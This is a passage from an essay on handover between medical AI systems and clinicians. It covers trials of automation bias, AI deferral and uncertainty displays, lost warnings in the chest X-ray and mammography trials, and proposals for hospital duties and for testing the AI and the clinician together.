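Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which clinicians trust the AI's output too much. This matters for handover because a system that flags an answer as doubtful often still shows that answer.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Assuming the errors did not affect the other three cases, this implies that scores on the flawed ones fell by about 23 percentage points. All of the physicians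 had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. The training may have reduced the drop in scores, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group, but it did not prevent it.

Experience doesn't fully protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. But 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would accept in a real product, so the effect may differ in practice.

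The FDA's exemption for decision support relies on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions before and after showing them an AI's answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

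### Ways of showing doubt

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to hide the answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can occur together. They handled the first three cases alone. For the next six, some saw all of the AI's predictions, while for others the software replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table compares decisions on the conditions that the AI got wrong:

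| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| A wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the additional unneeded treatments but not the additional missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient did not. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that the predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. They noted that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. A real system might do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

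This result weakens many estimates of how well deferral works. For example, the 2023 chest X-ray study described earlier simulated AI and physicians working together by combining their separate decisions, which assumes that a doctor treats a deferred case as if there were no AI. In the threshold formula, *q* should be the clinician's chance of error after a deferral, which may be higher than when the clinician works alone.

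Another remedy is to show clinicians how reliable the AI's answer is likely to be. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a number and traffic-light colour rating its accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the three additions made the difference. The case ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from different families, which may be a better guide than one chatbot's confidence rating for its own answer.

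In one study, pharmacists gained little from seeing a graph of the AI's probabilities. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists check photographs of filled prescriptions with AI advice. When the AI approved the wrong drug, pharmacists who saw the graph caught the mistake 83.3% of the time, against 76.7% for those who saw only plain advice. But each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw two such mistakes, so the difference is 25 catches out of 30 against 23. Across all prescriptions, pharmacists with the graph were right slightly less often (93.1% against 94.2%), mainly because they rejected more correct drugs that the AI had approved.

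Flagging some answers as uncertain can also make the others look more reliable than they are. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of showing an AI's certainty. In one, showing it improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians trusted the AI more and reviewed its work about 15% faster when they could see its uncertainty. That is an improvement only if the additional trust is warranted, so calibration still matters when a person makes the final decision.

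A doctor may not know how to respond to an AI's uncertainty score, even when it is accurate. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* points out that most clinical AI combines two kinds of uncertainty into a single score. The AI may have seen too few similar patients, in which case the doctor may need another test or an expert opinion. But if the illness itself is unpredictable, further tests may not help, and the doctor has to plan for several outcomes.

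### Warnings lost between clinicians

A clinician may respond sensibly to a warning and still fail to pass it on. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians who saw the pop-up decided to assess suicide risk at 121 visits, but Walsh and colleagues found a recorded assessment for only 63. For the rest, the next clinician could not tell from the notes whether anyone had asked. Some clinicians who overrode the blood pressure alerts commented that another physician should deal with the problem, but that physician can do so only if they find out about it.

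*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial to trace what happens after an AI warning. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested from primary care at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved X-rays it flagged as abnormal up the reporting queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritization. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritization and 46 without it, a difference that was not significant. Nick Woznitza told the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre that the bottleneck is everything that happens after reporting.

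In 53 of the 558 lung cancer cases, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist did not. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both did. The doctor who requests an X-ray normally acts on the radiologist's report, so probably no one acted on the AI's result. Some of the delay may have another cause, such as tumours that were harder to see.

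Passing on every X-ray the AI flags as suspicious would be expensive. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and expert reviewers found nothing that needed action in about three-quarters of those disagreements. A hospital could ask a second radiologist to settle only the disagreements that might be cancer, which would cost much less than scanning all of these patients.

### Where sorting worked

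Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that AI can direct clinicians' attention successfully. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with high scores.

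Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

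The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings over the next two years, according to raw counts in ecancer. Some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms until much later, or ever. But the improvement was in detecting invasive cancers, which can spread, not the earliest, contained ones. The results show that one radiologist can safely replace two for most mammograms and suggest, less firmly, that women benefit from the additional detection.

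The trial's design avoids most of the problems described above. A radiologist was going to read every image anyway, so nobody had to notice a pop-up or find an appointment for an unexpected patient. The AI also reduced the radiologists' work, which left them more time for the difficult images. But the trial did not test AI that decides alone, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

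AI support that helps radiologists in one setting can lead them to miss cancers in another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. AI support reduced false alarms but also lowered the share of cancers they detected from 81% to 75%. The developers had tuned that AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. A hospital that used such a tool on women who already had symptoms, among whom cancer is more common, could also miss more cancers.

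### What the law asks of one clinician

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it, according to an opinion article in BMJ Future Health (2026). The law professor W. Nicholson Price criticised this reliance on individual clinicians in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). In his account, bodies such as the FDA review products centrally, hospitals check them locally, and clinicians have to handle whatever those checks miss by catching errors, spotting bias and adjusting for the particular patient.

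Price called this "a hefty burden" that clinicians are poorly prepared to carry. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, his reasons are that many clinicians know little about how AI fails, have too little time to check it and tend to trust it. Small or poor hospitals can't afford proper local testing, so they rely on clinicians the most. Price added in an interview with Michigan Law that expert review defeats the purpose of some tools. An eye-screening tool that needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers is of little use in a town without one.

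In the short term, Price would have hospitals give the clinician a specific job, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from checking whether it is accurate. In the long run, he would have the FDA and other bodies test AI with minimal clinician oversight, so that it could work safely in places without specialists. Experts would then audit random samples of its decisions.

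Like the JAMA argument, his criticism applies most strongly to rules that make a clinician approve every output. Judging only the doubtful cases is less work, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that even this is harder than it seems. In a clinic without specialists, an AI that passed its tests would still encounter some patients it should not treat, so someone would have to arrange where to send them.

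### Duties on hospitals

If failures occur after the AI hands over a case, the law could impose duties on hospitals as well as developers. It could require hospitals to name who receives each type of case, provide enough staff and respond within a set time. These rules would also limit the use of flags to shift blame, because a hospital could not leave responsibility with a doctor who had no time to review the case.

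A deadline is useful only if the hospital has the staff to meet it. Suppose AI refers 200 patients a day and each takes 15 minutes of a clinician's time, or 50 hours in total. If the hospital provides only 45 hours a day, clinicians see 180 patients and leave 20 for the next day. After nine days, the backlog reaches a full day's work, and the hospital can no longer see everyone within 24 hours. It must then hire more staff or ask for a higher referral threshold. A regulator that set the threshold without considering staffing could make the deadline impossible to meet.

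National guidance in England says that patients with a suspicious chest X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but hospitals routinely miss this deadline, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre. Organising the response in advance can help much more than setting a deadline. In an earlier, smaller trial that Woznitza and colleagues cite, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

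The evidence for compulsory training is weaker. Jabbour and colleagues found that deferral raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, and by two points among those who had. But the groups differed in other ways, such as the experienced group having more physicians, and the study was too small to compare them reliably. The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions found that knowing more about AI either had no effect on clinicians' decisions or made them worse. Practice with a particular tool's deferrals may help more than general lessons about AI, but these studies did not test that.

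In the United States, Medicare could add such duties to the safety conditions that hospitals must meet for payment, which would reach further than FDA rules on manufacturers. In Europe, Article 26 of the AI Act would require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no staffing level or response time, and for medical devices it faces the same delays and doubts as the rest of the Act.

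### Testing the AI and the clinician together

A regulator could instead test whether patients get the right care after a handover and let hospitals decide how to achieve it. Price recommends monitoring AI and clinicians as one system once the AI is in use, and a regulator could also test them together before approval. The developer would give clinicians realistic cases, some without AI and some in which the product deferred or raised a flag. To pass, the developer would have to show that clinicians missed no more of the dangerous cases after a deferral than they did without AI.

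Such a test need not be expensive. A developer would need about 300 decisions in each group about patients who need treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42%. The number would be somewhat higher because each clinician makes several decisions. Jabbour and colleagues offered each participant a $50 gift card, for a total of about $13,000. A test like theirs would have shown that the message "the model defers to you" led to missed treatments, whereas a test of the AI alone would have counted those deferrals as successes.

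Tests on written cases can't reproduce a busy ward, where the clinician may have dismissed 30 other alerts that day. A product that passes with staff at a teaching hospital may fail in a clinic with fewer specialists. Hospitals would therefore need to keep checking a few things after purchase, such as how many flags clinicians act on, how quickly they do so, and what happens to patients whose flags they override.

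None of these duties would help much with a chatbot that people use at home, because no hospital is involved until the user decides to go. The warning goes to the patient, who may be frightened, confused or worried about the bill. To find out whether those warnings work, the company or a regulator would have to follow up with users the chatbot told to seek urgent care and ask whether they did.
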